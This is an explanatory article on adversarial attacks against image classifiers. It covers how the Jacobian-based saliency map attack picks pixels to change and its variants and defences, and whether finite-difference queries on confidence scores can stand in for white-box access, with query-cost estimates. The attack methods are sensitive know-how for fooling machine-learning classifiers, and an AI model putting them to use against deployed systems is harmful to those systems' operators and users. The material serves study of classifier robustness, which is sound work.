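# Adversarial attacks using only a classifier's confidence scores, and why Jacobian saliency attacks need white-box access

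## Classifiers, confidence scores and what an attacker can see

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes a picture slightly so that the classifier misclassifies it. The attacker alters only the picture, not the trained classifier. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, traces adversarial attacks on spam filters to 2004 and on deep neural networks to 2013. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes an early case in which changes too small for people to notice led a network to label a picture of a vehicle as an ostrich.

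The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) chooses which pixels to change using derivatives computed through the network's weights. Many attackers can't access the weights, but they can send images to the classifier and read its output, which is often a confidence score for each class. Score-based attacks use only these scores. How well the scores can replace the weights depends on what the classifier computes and how much of that the attacker can see.

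### From pixels to scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 of them, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour picture has three per pixel, so Inception-v3, a network that researchers often attack, takes 268,203 values for a picture of 299 by 299 pixels. The network passes these values through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights fixed during training, adds the results and applies a simple activation function. The result is one raw value per class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative.

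A last function, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Writing $Z_k$ for the logit of class $k$ and $F_k$ for its confidence score,

$$F_k = \frac{e^{Z_k}}{\sum_i e^{Z_i}}$$

A classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, might give a photograph of a cat logits of 4.0, 2.0 and 1.0. The exponentials of these logits are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by the total gives scores of 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox. The classifier's label is the class with the highest score, here "cat".

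An attacker who receives every softmax score with enough digits can work out the logits up to one shared constant. The constant stays unknown because adding the same number to all three logits, such as 5, leaves the scores unchanged. The attacker can still calculate the differences between logits from the scores. For example, the natural logarithm of 0.844 minus the natural logarithm of 0.114 is 2.0, which is the gap between the cat and dog logits.

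### What counts as a successful attack

An adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong even though it is close to one the classifier gets right. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack aims at one class chosen in advance, which is harder. In the cat photograph, for example, an attacker who wants "fox" has to raise the lowest of the three scores above the other two. The difficulty also depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report results separately for a random target class, the easiest one and the hardest one.

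The literature mostly uses three measures of how close an adversarial image is to the original. The $L_0$ distance is the number of pixels changed. The $L_2$ distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel.

The $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances can give very different measurements of the same change to an image. If one pixel of a 784-pixel image changes from black to white, all three equal 1. If every pixel is brightened by 0.05 instead, $L_0$ is 784, $L_2$ is 1.4 and $L_\infty$ is 0.05. A limit of ten changed pixels permits the first change and forbids the second, while a limit of 0.1 on the change to any pixel does the reverse. JSMA works under the first kind of limit. Most black-box attacks work under a limit on $L_2$ or $L_\infty$, which Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023)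 describe in *BlackboxBench* as the most common measures. Success rates for JSMA and for a typical score-based attack therefore usually describe different tasks, and comparing them proves little.

In colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, whereas JSMA counts each value separately. A pixel with all three values changed therefore counts as 1 under their method and 3 under JSMA. Carlini and Wagner also concede that no distance of this kind matches human perception perfectly.

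### Levels of access

JSMA assumes an attacker who knows the network's architecture and weights. Such an attacker can run a private copy of the network, read its logits and compute any derivative without contacting the real system. The only stronger attacker in Papernot and colleagues' ranking also has the training data, which JSMA does not use. Papernot and colleagues use "architecture" to mean both the layout of the layers and the weights, so some readers have wrongly thought that knowing the layout is enough.

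An attacker without access to the weights may still be able to submit any picture and receive a score for every class. Each submission is a query, and the query budget is the limit on the number of queries, whether it comes from price, speed or fear of detection.

A service with thousands of classes rarely returns scores for all of them. It gives scores for the top few, sometimes only for the first. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, consider this the usual arrangement for commercial services, yet only one of the 164 attacks they surveyed was designed for it. An attacker has less information if the classifier returns only a label, and least if they cannot query it at all before the real attack. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone writing malware to evade a detector that runs only on the victim's side.

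The cat photograph illustrates what each attacker can see. Suppose a small change to the picture moves the logits from 4.0, 2.0 and 1.0 to 3.9, 2.1 and 1.0.

| Access | Original photograph | After the small change |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | Logits 4.0, 2.0, 1.0; all scores; every derivative | Logits 3.9, 2.1, 1.0; all scores; every derivative |
| All scores | Cat 0.844, dog 0.114, fox 0.042 | Cat 0.819, dog 0.135, fox 0.045 |
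| Top score only | Cat 0.844 | Cat 0.819 |
| Label only | Cat | Cat |
| No queries | Nothing | Nothing |

An attacker who sees only the top score can tell that the change lowered the score for "cat", but not whether it raised the score for "dog" or "fox". This is a serious limitation for a targeted attack, which tries to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class.

Researchers have used "black-box" for nearly every row of this table except the first. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) define it as access to all class probabilities and treat the lower levels as further restrictions. Suya and colleagues, like Zheng and colleagues, include attackers who send no queries. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) call that case "no-box" and keep "black-box" for attackers who can query. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge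 (2017) complained in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that the older word "oracle" also leaves open what information the attacker uses.

The meaning of "white-box" also varies. NIST's definition includes knowledge of the training data, and its guide classes an attacker who has the parameters but not the data as "gray-box". Few people call JSMA a gray-box attack, but it is one under a literal reading of the guide, because it needs the model's parameters and not its training data.

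From here on, white-box access means knowing the classifier's architecture and weights, with or without the training data. Black-box access means only being able to submit inputs and read outputs. A score-based attack is a black-box attack that uses the returned scores, and a label-only attack (many papers call it "decision-based") uses only the predicted class.

### What a derivative tells an attacker

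The derivative of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel's value changes. If the cat score has a derivative of −0.3 at some pixel, brightening that pixel by 0.1 lowers the score by about 0.03. The sign gives the direction in which to change the pixel, and the size gives how much the score moves for a given change. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) ranked pixels by the size of this derivative, on the reasoning that those with the largest derivatives need the least change to move the score most.

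Backpropagation computes these rates from the weights. The attacker first runs the image forward through the network and stores the intermediate values, then works backwards from one output, multiplying at each layer by that layer's weights and by the slope of its activation function. Papernot and colleagues illustrate their method on a network small enough to write out, with two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, two neurons in the middle and one output $F$. For the second input the calculation comes to

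$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2} = \varphi'(z_o)\,\big[\,w_{31}\,\varphi'(z_1)\,w_{12} + w_{32}\,\varphi'(z_2)\,w_{22}\,\big]$$

Here each $w$ is a weight, each $z$ is the weighted sum that enters a neuron, and $\varphi'$ is the slope of the activation function at that point. Each term in the bracket represents one route from $x_2$ to the output, through one of the two middle neurons. Every factor is a weight or depends on weights. An attacker without the weights cannot fill in the formula, as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) points out for black-box attacks in general, and can only estimate the result from how the output responds to changes in the input.

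Papernot and colleagues trained this small network to return 1 only when both inputs round to 1. It returns 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43). The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is close to zero over most of the range but spikes sharply between those two points. Anyone who can compute the derivative can see that changing $x_2$ by 0.06 there will flip the answer.

An attacker who has the weights can also compute derivatives efficiently. One backward pass gives the derivatives of one output with respect to all inputs. The full table of derivatives, the Jacobian, takes one such pass per class. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), each pass typically takes two to three times as much computation as running the network once. The Jacobian for the three-class example therefore takes the computation of six to nine runs, whether the picture has 784 values or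 268,203.

### The margin, and why a number beats a label

Score-based attackers usually reduce the returned scores to a single number called the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. For the cat photograph, the small change lowers the margin from 0.730 to 0.684. An untargeted attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero, and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) uses this test. A targeted attacker instead tracks the highest score among the non-target classes minus the target's score. With fox as the target, the small change lowers this difference from 0.802 to 0.774.

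The label is "cat" both before and after the change, so a label-only attacker learns only that the change was not enough. An attacker who sees the scores also learns that it helped, and can keep it and add another. If the margin had risen, the attacker could have tried the opposite change next. Almost every small change to a confidently classified photograph leaves the label the same, so a thousand queries may all return the same label. Small changes can flip the label near the border between two classes, so Brendel and colleagues start their label-only attack from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, and move it towards the original while keeping it wrong.

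In targeted attacks on the same Inception-v3 network, Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries with all the scores and about 2.7 million with only the top label. Part of that gap comes from the algorithms available in 2018. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still treats score-based attacks as generally the stronger kind. But extra information helps only if the algorithm can use it well, and Suya and colleagues found that a label-only attack mostly beat two that also used the top score.

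Scores can also barely change when the logits do. Suppose the network classifies another photograph as a cat with much higher confidence, with logits of 12, 2 and 1. The cat score is 0.99994. Applying the same shift as before, subtracting 0.1 from the cat logit and adding 0.1 to the dog logit, lowers the score to 0.99993. The logits changed as much as they did for the first photograph, but the score changed about two thousand times less, because softmax flattens out when one class dominates.

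Carlini and Wagner had this problem even with white-box access. They compared several quantities an attack might minimise, using randomly chosen target classes and a network that classifies handwritten digits. With one version of their search, minimising a margin between probabilities produced an adversarial example for 44% of images, while minimising the same margin between logits produced one for every image.

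Black-box attackers do not see logits, but they can get most of the benefit by taking the logarithm of each score before subtracting. Chen and colleagues do this and call the step essential to their attack. In the example, the gap between the log scores of cat and dog falls by 0.2 for both the sure cat (from 10.0 to 9.8) and the less sure one (from 2.0 to 1.8). This works only if the service returns enough digits. If it rounds to three decimals, the sure cat scores 1.000 both before and after the change, and the attacker learns nothing beyond the label.

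## How the Jacobian-based saliency map attack works

In the two-input network, a spike in the derivative shows where a small change to one input flips the output. The derivative stays small whenever either input is near 0, so Papernot and colleagues expect adversarial examples to be harder to find near (1, 0) than near (1, 0.4). With only two inputs, an attacker could learn this by trying a few hundred values. But a digit classifier with 784 input pixels and ten classes has 7,840 derivatives for every image, and changing a pixel to raise the score of the attacker's chosen class often raises the scores of other classes too.

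JSMA uses these derivatives to choose which pixels to change. The attacker supplies an image, a target class, a limit on how many pixels may change, and an amount $\theta$ by which to change each one. In each round, the attack computes the Jacobian, scores the pixels with a saliency map, and changes the pixels that score highest.

### The Jacobian, layer by layer

In JSMA, the Jacobian's entry for pixel $i$ and class $j$ is $\partial F_j/\partial x_i$, the derivative of the output for class $j$ with respect to that pixel. Papernot and colleagues call the Jacobian the forward derivative to distinguish it from the gradient used in training, which is the derivative of a cost function with respect to the network's weights.

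They also run the chain rule forwards, from the pixels to the classes. Write $H_{k,p}$ for the output of neuron $p$ in layer $k$, $W_{k,p}$ for the weights that feed it, $b_{k,p}$ for its bias (a constant added to its input) and $f'$ for the slope of its activation function. Then

$$\frac{\partial H_{k,p}}{\partial x_i} = f'\big(W_{k,p}\cdot H_{k-1}+b_{k,p}\big)\;\Big(W_{k,p}\cdot\frac{\partial H_{k-1}}{\partial x_i}\Big)$$

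The formula calculates how fast a neuron's output changes with pixel $i$ from the same rates in the layer below. Suppose the outputs of two neurons change at rates of 0.5 and −0.2, and a neuron in the next layer has weights of 2 and 1 for them. The weighted sum of the rates is 2(0.5) + 1(−0.2) = 0.8. If the slope of that neuron's activation function is 0.25, its output changes at a rate of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Repeating this up to the last layer gives one entry of the Jacobian for each class.

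Backpropagation computes the same Jacobian in ten passes for a digit classifier, while the forward method needs one pass for each of the 784 pixels. Either way, the network must have no loops, and its activation functions must be differentiable. Papernot and colleagues note that recurrent networks, which have loops, would need an adapted version.

### The saliency map

The attacker wants pixels that raise the target's output and lower the others. For target class $t$, the adversarial saliency map gives pixel $i$ the score

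$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j\neq t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0\\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\displaystyle\sum_{j\neq t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The top line sets a pixel's score to zero if brightening it would lower the target class's output or raise the combined output of the other classes. Any other pixel's score is the product of the sizes of the two effects. If brightening a pixel raises the target at a rate of 2 and lowers the rest at a total rate of 3, the pixel scores 6. A pixel with rates of 4 and 1 scores only 4, even though it raises the target faster.

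A second map, used for darkening pixels, reverses both conditions. It keeps pixels that, when darkened, would raise the target class's score and lower the combined score of the other classes.

The map uses only two numbers per pixel, the derivative of the target class's output and the sum of the derivatives for all other classes. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, point out that attacks using the full Jacobian require computation that grows with the number of classes, and they count JSMA among these attacks. But the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so an attacker who first adds up the outputs of the other classes can get both numbers with two backward passes, however many classes the network has.

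### Why JSMA changes two pixels at a time

Very few single pixels pass both tests, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs of pixels instead. They give an example with made-up derivatives:

| | Effect on target class | Total effect on other classes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | Rejected: the other classes rise |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | Rejected: the target falls |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | Accepted, with a score of 26.55 |

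Each pixel offsets a small flaw in the other. The example also shows how strict the single-pixel rule is, since it gives the first pixel a score of zero even though brightening that pixel alone would raise the target fifty times as fast as it raises the rest.

For a pair of pixels $p$ and $q$, the attacker computes

$$\alpha = \sum_{i\in\{p,q\}}\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i},\qquad \beta = \sum_{i\in\{p,q\}}\ \sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}$$

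and picks the pair with the largest $-\alpha\beta$ among those with $\alpha>0$ and $\beta<0$. A 784-pixel image has 306,936 pairs. Groups of three or more would relax the rule further, but the number of combinations grows steeply with the size of the group.

### Changing the pixels and knowing when to stop

In the main experiments $\theta$ is 1, so each change turns a pixel fully white. Papernot and colleagues chose this value because smaller steps made the attack change more pixels. The attack stops considering a pixel once its value reaches 0 or 1, so with $\theta=1$ it changes each pixel at most once.

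After each change, the attacker runs the network again. The attack stops when the network assigns the target class, when no pixels remain to search, or when the attacker reaches the limit on rounds. If the attacker can change at most 14.5% of the pixels in a 784-pixel image and changes two per round, the limit is 56 rounds.

If none of these conditions holds, the attacker computes a new Jacobian, since the derivatives at the altered image differ from those at the original. The new saliency scores are still only a rough guide to what the next step will do, because a derivative describes a very small change, whereas turning a black pixel white is the largest change that pixel allows.

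### Logits or probabilities

The formulas above use $F$, the classifier's probabilities. In their implementation, however, Papernot and colleagues differentiate the logits, the values just before softmax. They explain that softmax produces extreme derivative values, which make the saliency map less accurate.

In the two cat photographs from the previous section, suppose a pixel raises the dog logit at a rate of 1 and lowers the cat logit at the same rate. The dog score then rises at a rate of 0.20 in the less sure photograph and 0.00009 in the surer one. The formula behind these numbers is

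$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} = F_t\left(\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k F_k\frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The small factor $F_t$ is the same for every pixel in an image, so in exact arithmetic it would shrink all the saliency scores equally and leave their order unchanged. It causes problems when numbers become too small for the computer to store. Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds such numbers to zero.

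The choice of layer also changes what the saliency map measures. Probabilities add up to 1, so the derivatives of the other classes always sum to minus the target's derivative. Both rejection conditions are then the same test, and the score is the square of the target's derivative, so the best pair is the two pixels with the largest target derivatives. Logits have no fixed total, so changing a pixel can raise the target's logit and the sum of the others at once. The second condition and the search over pairs therefore make a difference only with logits.

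### The experiments on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using LeNet, a small network that classified 99.4% of the test images correctly. They first attacked one image of each digit, with no limit on how many pixels could change. The attack made LeNet misclassify each digit as each of the other nine, succeeding in all 90 combinations.

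They then ran it on 30,000 images, targeting each of the nine wrong digits in turn and allowing changes to at most 14.5% of the pixels. Of these 270,000 attempts, 97.1% succeeded. The successful ones changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784, and each image took less than a second. In a smaller run of 9,000 attempts that darkened pixels instead, 64.7% succeeded. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening removes information the network needs to recognise any digit.

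Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, and 1 and 7 were hard to reach as targets. Papernot and colleagues tracked the probabilities during the attack and found that the difficult cases needed more pixel changes to leave the original class. After that, reaching the target took about the same effort in every case. They could also predict the difficulty from the first saliency map, since attacks were harder when fewer pixel pairs had a score above zero.

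The 97.1% success rate depends on the network. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, ran JSMA on another LeNet with the same limit on changed pixels, and it succeeded in only 87.3% of attempts on test images. On a second LeNet, which fitted its training data less closely, it succeeded in 96.7%. They attribute the first network's lower rate to its better accuracy. That network differed from the 2015 one mainly in accuracy on training images, which was 99.98% compared with 98.93%. Their test accuracies were 99.49% and 99.41%, so accuracy on new images explains little of the difference in success rates.

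Papernot and colleagues also recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to see whether the altered digits remained readable. People correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of digits in which the attack had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% of those in which it had changed more. When the change to each pixel, $\theta$, was between −0.7 and 0.7, people did about as well as on the originals.

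Papernot and colleagues conclude that people cannot perceive the changes, but they didn't test this. They asked participants whether they saw a digit and which one it was, not whether the image looked altered, and a white speckle on a black background is easy to notice. Carlini and Wagner describe the results of their own few-pixel attack on the same kind of digits as visually noticeable, although it changes fewer pixels than JSMA. Papernot and colleagues also found that neighbouring pixels always differed more in the adversarial images than in the originals, which is a simple sign of alteration.

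### How the two versions compare

Carlini and Wagner gave the two versions their current names, JSMA-Z for logits and JSMA-F for probabilities. They needed the distinction because Papernot's group had used logits in the original attack but probabilities when testing their own defence, defensive distillation.

Defensive distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a constant called the temperature, then removes the division when the network is used. The network learns to compensate during training, so its logits are far larger in use. At a temperature of 100, Carlini and Wagner measured an average total logit size of 482, against 5.8 without the defence. With logits this large, softmax is so flat that the derivatives round to zero. The attack success that Papernot's group reported on digits fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 0.5% at 100. That drop is weak evidence of robustness,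 because JSMA-F had no usable derivatives.

JSMA-Z avoids the rounding, but Carlini and Wagner found that it also failed on distilled networks. They attribute this to the attack treating all logits as equally important. Suppose changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. The attack does not select the pixel, even though the least likely class still has almost no chance of being predicted. This happens more often when the logits are larger.

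In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, Wiyatno and Xu (2018) found that JSMA-F succeeded on only 0.1% of digits at a distillation temperature of 100, but that the logit version, JSMA-Z, succeeded on all of them when it brightened pixels. They note that the second result conflicts with Carlini and Wagner's but do not explain why. Both papers therefore support the claim that distillation defeats JSMA-F, but they disagree about JSMA-Z.

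On undefended networks the evidence is mixed. With randomly chosen targets, Carlini and Wagner's JSMA-F changed an average of 45 pixels per digit, while JSMA-Z changed 56. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, JSMA-F changed more pixels than JSMA-Z, averaging 110 compared with 58. Wiyatno and Xu found that using probabilities worked better on both the digits and CIFAR-10, often by a wide margin.

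They compared these with two variants of their own. The untargeted variant picks pixels that lower the classifier's output for the correct class, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a target class. With the maximal variant, the attacker also doesn't have to choose between brightening and darkening pixels. In each round, it scores every pair of pixels for every class and in both directions, then makes the change with the highest score. The table gives the average number of values changed on networks distilled at a temperature of 1, which behaved much like ordinary networks.

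| Attack | Digits, probabilities | Digits, logits | Photographs, probabilities | Photographs, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, brightening | 17.9 | 52.0 | 15.5 | 42.2 |
| JSMA, darkening | 16.9 | 44.5 | 19.3 | 54.3 |
| Untargeted, brightening | 18.8 | 20.0 | 18.6 | 22.6 |
| Maximal | 14.1 | 15.3 | 19.1 | 25.7 |

With no limit on the number of rounds, at least 99% of the attacks in every cell succeeded. The two JSMA rows count only the easiest target class for each image, which an attacker would have to find by trying all nine. Even with that advantage, JSMA needed more changes than the maximal variant on digits. On photographs, JSMA with probabilities and brightening did best. The maximal variant's main benefit is that one run replaces the search for an easy target and a direction.

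Wiyatno and Xu also tried steps of 0.1 instead of 1 and capped the change to any pixel at 0.5. On digits, the maximal variant then altered about 31 pixels rather than 15, but the Euclidean distance from the original fell from 3.04 to 1.71. An attacker who cares more about visibility than the pixel count may prefer the smaller steps.

### Weighting the classes

Combey and colleagues set out to correct the equal treatment of logits. Their weighted variant multiplies each wrong class's derivative by that class's current probability, so classes with no real chance of winning barely count. They derive the weights from the logarithm of the target's probability, whose derivative is

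$$\frac{\partial \log F_t}{\partial x_i} = (1-F_t)\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k\neq t}F_k\frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The target gains probability when the first term is large and the weighted sum is negative. The weighted variant keeps JSMA's structure of two conditions and a product but replaces the plain sum with this weighted one.

The difference shows in the cat photograph that the classifier is less sure about, which scores 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox. Suppose the attacker wants "dog" and considers two pixels, each of which raises the dog logit at a rate of 1.

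| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on cat logit | −2 | +2 |
| Effect on fox logit | +3 | −4 |
| Plain sum for cat and fox | +1: JSMA rejects it | −2: JSMA accepts it |
| Weighted sum for cat and fox | −1.56: the variant accepts it | +1.52: the variant rejects it |
| Effect on the log of the dog score | +2.45 | −0.63 |

JSMA wrongly rejects pixel A because of a rise in the fox logit that hardly matters, and it wrongly selects pixel B, which would make "dog" less likely.

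The Taylor variant adds a second correction by multiplying each derivative by how far the pixel can rise before it reaches its maximum. A pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, so it scores lower than a dark pixel with the same derivatives. This addresses part of the step-size problem, since the score now reflects how far each pixel will move.

Combey and colleagues tested all three attacks on every correctly classified test image, targeting each of the nine wrong classes and allowing at most 56 rounds.

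| | Digits: success | Digits: values changed | Photographs: success | Photographs: values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| Weighted | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| Taylor | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the weights, which add only a few multiplications to each round. Both variants were also faster than JSMA because they needed fewer rounds. Attacking 1,000 digits one at a time took 3,964 seconds with JSMA, 3,092 with the weighted variant and 2,797 with the Taylor variant.

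### What the search over pairs costs

All these results come from small images. Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on Inception-v3 because the attack would have to compare every pair of input values in each round, and the model's 268,203 input values form about 36 billion pairs. When they scored single pixels instead, JSMA's success rate fell dramatically, so they recorded both versions as failing on every image.

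An attacker can reduce this cost, so Carlini and Wagner overstate it when they call it inherent. If two other pixels each do at least as much as a given pixel to raise the target output and to lower the others, one of them can always replace that pixel in a pair without reducing the score. The attacker can therefore discard every such pixel before comparing pairs and still find the best pair. JSMA-F doesn't require comparing pairs at all, because the best pair is the two pixels with the largest target derivatives. A failure recorded because of computing cost doesn't show that the attack would fail on large pictures, though neither shortcut guarantees that it would succeed.

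JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds some, while Carlini and Wagner's own few-pixel attack starts by allowing every pixel to change and then narrows the set. At each step, their attack finds an adversarial image a small Euclidean distance from the original and restores the pixel that contributes least, stopping when it can restore no more. With random targets, it changed 16 pixels per digit and 13 per CIFAR-10 photograph, and it succeeded on every Inception-v3 picture, changing 410 pixels on average.

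This precision makes Carlini and Wagner's attack slow. They estimated that it was two to ten times slower than their optimised version of JSMA. Combey and colleagues measured a larger gap against their own JSMA variants. Making nine adversarial versions of one CIFAR-10 photograph took about an hour and a half with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 100 seconds with theirs. In an untargeted test on 1,000 traffic signs, a combination of the maximal and weighted variants took under two hours and changed 15.5 values on average, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took three days and changed 13.6. Combey and colleagues acknowledge that their variants still need too much computation for large images.

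Even on small images, the saliency map may not be the best way to choose pixels. Sheatsley and colleagues, including Patrick McDaniel, who co-developed JSMA, built 192 few-pixel attacks by recombining parts of well-known ones. They ranked the attacks by how many pixels each needed to bring a digit classifier's accuracy below 1%. JSMA came about 30th, and the best attack needed 41% fewer pixels than JSMA. Replacing JSMA's saliency map with one from another attack, or using the plain gradient with no map, almost always improved the result. Their JSMA was untargeted and changed one pixel at a time, so the ranking is stronger evidence against the map's way of scoring pixels than against the targeted attack that changes pixels in pairs.

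## Does the saliency attack really need white-box access?

Every version of JSMA described so far takes its derivatives from the network's weights, which is why it usually counts as a white-box attack. Chen and colleagues, for example, list it among the "open-box" attacks, their term for white-box ones. They argue that these attacks depend on backpropagation, which an attacker cannot run without knowing the inside of the network. Written out in full, the argument is:

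1. In every round, JSMA needs the derivatives of the class outputs with respect to the pixels.
2. JSMA computes those derivatives from the network's weights.
3. A black-box attacker does not have the weights.
4. Therefore, a black-box attacker cannot run JSMA.

The three premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The second premise only describes how JSMA obtains its derivatives. The conclusion would follow only if nobody could obtain them without the weights, but an attacker can estimate them by changing a pixel slightly and measuring how far the scores move. How well these estimates can replace exact derivatives depends on how many queries they require and on whether JSMA uses probabilities or logits.

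### What the inventors of JSMA assumed

Papernot and colleagues write that their algorithms use only knowledge of the network's "architecture", which in their paper includes the weights. They claim only that this knowledge is sufficient. They ask in their introduction how little knowledge an attack requires, but they cannot answer this from their experiments, which tested only an attacker who has the weights.

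Their ranking of attackers also includes one with "oracle" access, who can submit inputs and read the resulting classifications. They note that this attacker could study how changes in the input relate to changes in the output, and they compare this to differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers. They don't develop the idea, but an attacker without the weights would estimate a derivative by comparing changes in this way.

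### Measuring the Jacobian with queries

To estimate the derivatives for pixel $i$, the attacker submits the image once as it is and once with that pixel raised by a small step $h$. For each class $j$,

$$\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{F_j(x+h\,e_i)-F_j(x)}{h}$$

where $e_i$ stands for a change to pixel $i$ alone. This is a finite difference. In the less sure cat photograph, take a pixel that raises the dog logit at a rate of 1 and lowers the cat logit at the same rate. Raising the pixel by 0.01 changes the dog score from 0.1142 to 0.1162, which gives an estimated derivative of 0.199. The exact value is 0.198. The same query also gives estimates of −0.23 for cat and 0.03 for fox, because the classifier returns all its scores together.

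For an image with $M$ input values, the attacker needs one query for the original image and one for each value, or $M+1$ in total. This agrees with *Coherence-based Approximate Derivatives via Web of Affine Spaces Optimization* (2025), where the first finite difference takes two runs of the function and each additional difference at the same input takes one more run.

A two-sided difference compares the scores when a pixel is raised by $h$ with the scores when it is lowered by $h$. Its error shrinks with the square of $h$ rather than with $h$, but it takes $2M$ queries. For a digit classifier with ten classes, that is 1,568 queries, because each query returns all ten scores. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* gives a higher figure because it counts each output separately. Its formula, twice the number of inputs times the number of outputs, would give 15,680 for the same classifier.

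The images also restrict the choice of step. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are black and cannot be made any darker, so the attacker has to use one-sided differences for them. Carlini and Wagner point out that an ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the classifier accepts only such files, the smallest possible step is 1/255, or about 0.004.

### How accurate the measured derivatives are

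In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues ran the same targeted attack with exact derivatives and with two-sided finite differences. They tested it on six networks whose training had included adversarial examples, which might be expected to make them more resistant.

| Network's training data | Exact derivatives | Finite differences |
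|---|---|---|
| Digits, with one-step adversarial examples | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Digits, with examples from several networks | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Digits, with many-step adversarial examples | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, with one-step adversarial examples | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, with examples from several networks | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with many-step adversarial examples | 18.1% | 18.3% |

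The success rates never differ by more than two percentage points, so this attack works almost equally well with measured or exact derivatives. But it uses only the sign of each derivative and may change every pixel. JSMA also depends on the sizes of the derivatives, because it has to find the two best pixels among hundreds or thousands. The results show that finite differences can be accurate, but they aren't a direct test of JSMA.

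Researchers often explain a classifier's decisions with saliency maps built from derivatives, and they too may lack access to the model. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) describes a method that sends the model many noisy copies of an image and estimates the derivatives from its outputs. A saliency map therefore doesn't require backpropagation, whether it is used for explanation or attack.

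### What one Jacobian costs

The table compares the queries needed to measure one full Jacobian with the backward passes needed to compute it from the weights.

| Images | Input values | One-sided queries | Two-sided queries | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 785 | 1,568 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | 3,073 | 6,144 | 10 |
| Inception-v3 pictures | 268,203 | 268,204 | 536,406 | 1,000 |

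The last column is larger than JSMA requires, since two backward passes can give both numbers that its saliency map uses for each pixel. Even ten backward passes take about as much computation as 20 to 30 runs of the network, while a finite-difference estimate on a digit takes at least 785 runs.

The gap arises because the two methods fill in the Jacobian in different directions. A finite difference gives the effect of one pixel on every class, whereas a backward pass, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes, gives the effect of every pixel on one class. Image classifiers have far more pixels than classes, so the backward pass takes much less computation. According to *Coherence-based Approximate Derivatives via Web of Affine Spaces Optimization*, backpropagation is generally the only way to compute derivatives one output at a time. An attacker limited to queries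 must therefore work pixel by pixel.

*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* includes timings that show how the gap grows with the number of inputs. For a physics formula with a single output, finding all the derivatives by finite differences took 6.9 times as long as evaluating the formula once with 8 inputs, and 28.6 times as long with 50. The backward method took about twice as long as one evaluation in both cases.

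JSMA also needs a new Jacobian in every round. In the original experiments, successful attacks changed about 32 pixels, two at a time, so a typical attack took about 16 rounds. Measuring the derivatives for those rounds would take about 12,600 one-sided queries or 25,100 two-sided ones, or slightly fewer if the attacker skipped pixels that were already white. An attack that used all 56 permitted rounds would take about 44,000 one-sided or 88,000 two-sided queries. Repeating all 270,000 attempts in the original study this way would take more than three billion queries.

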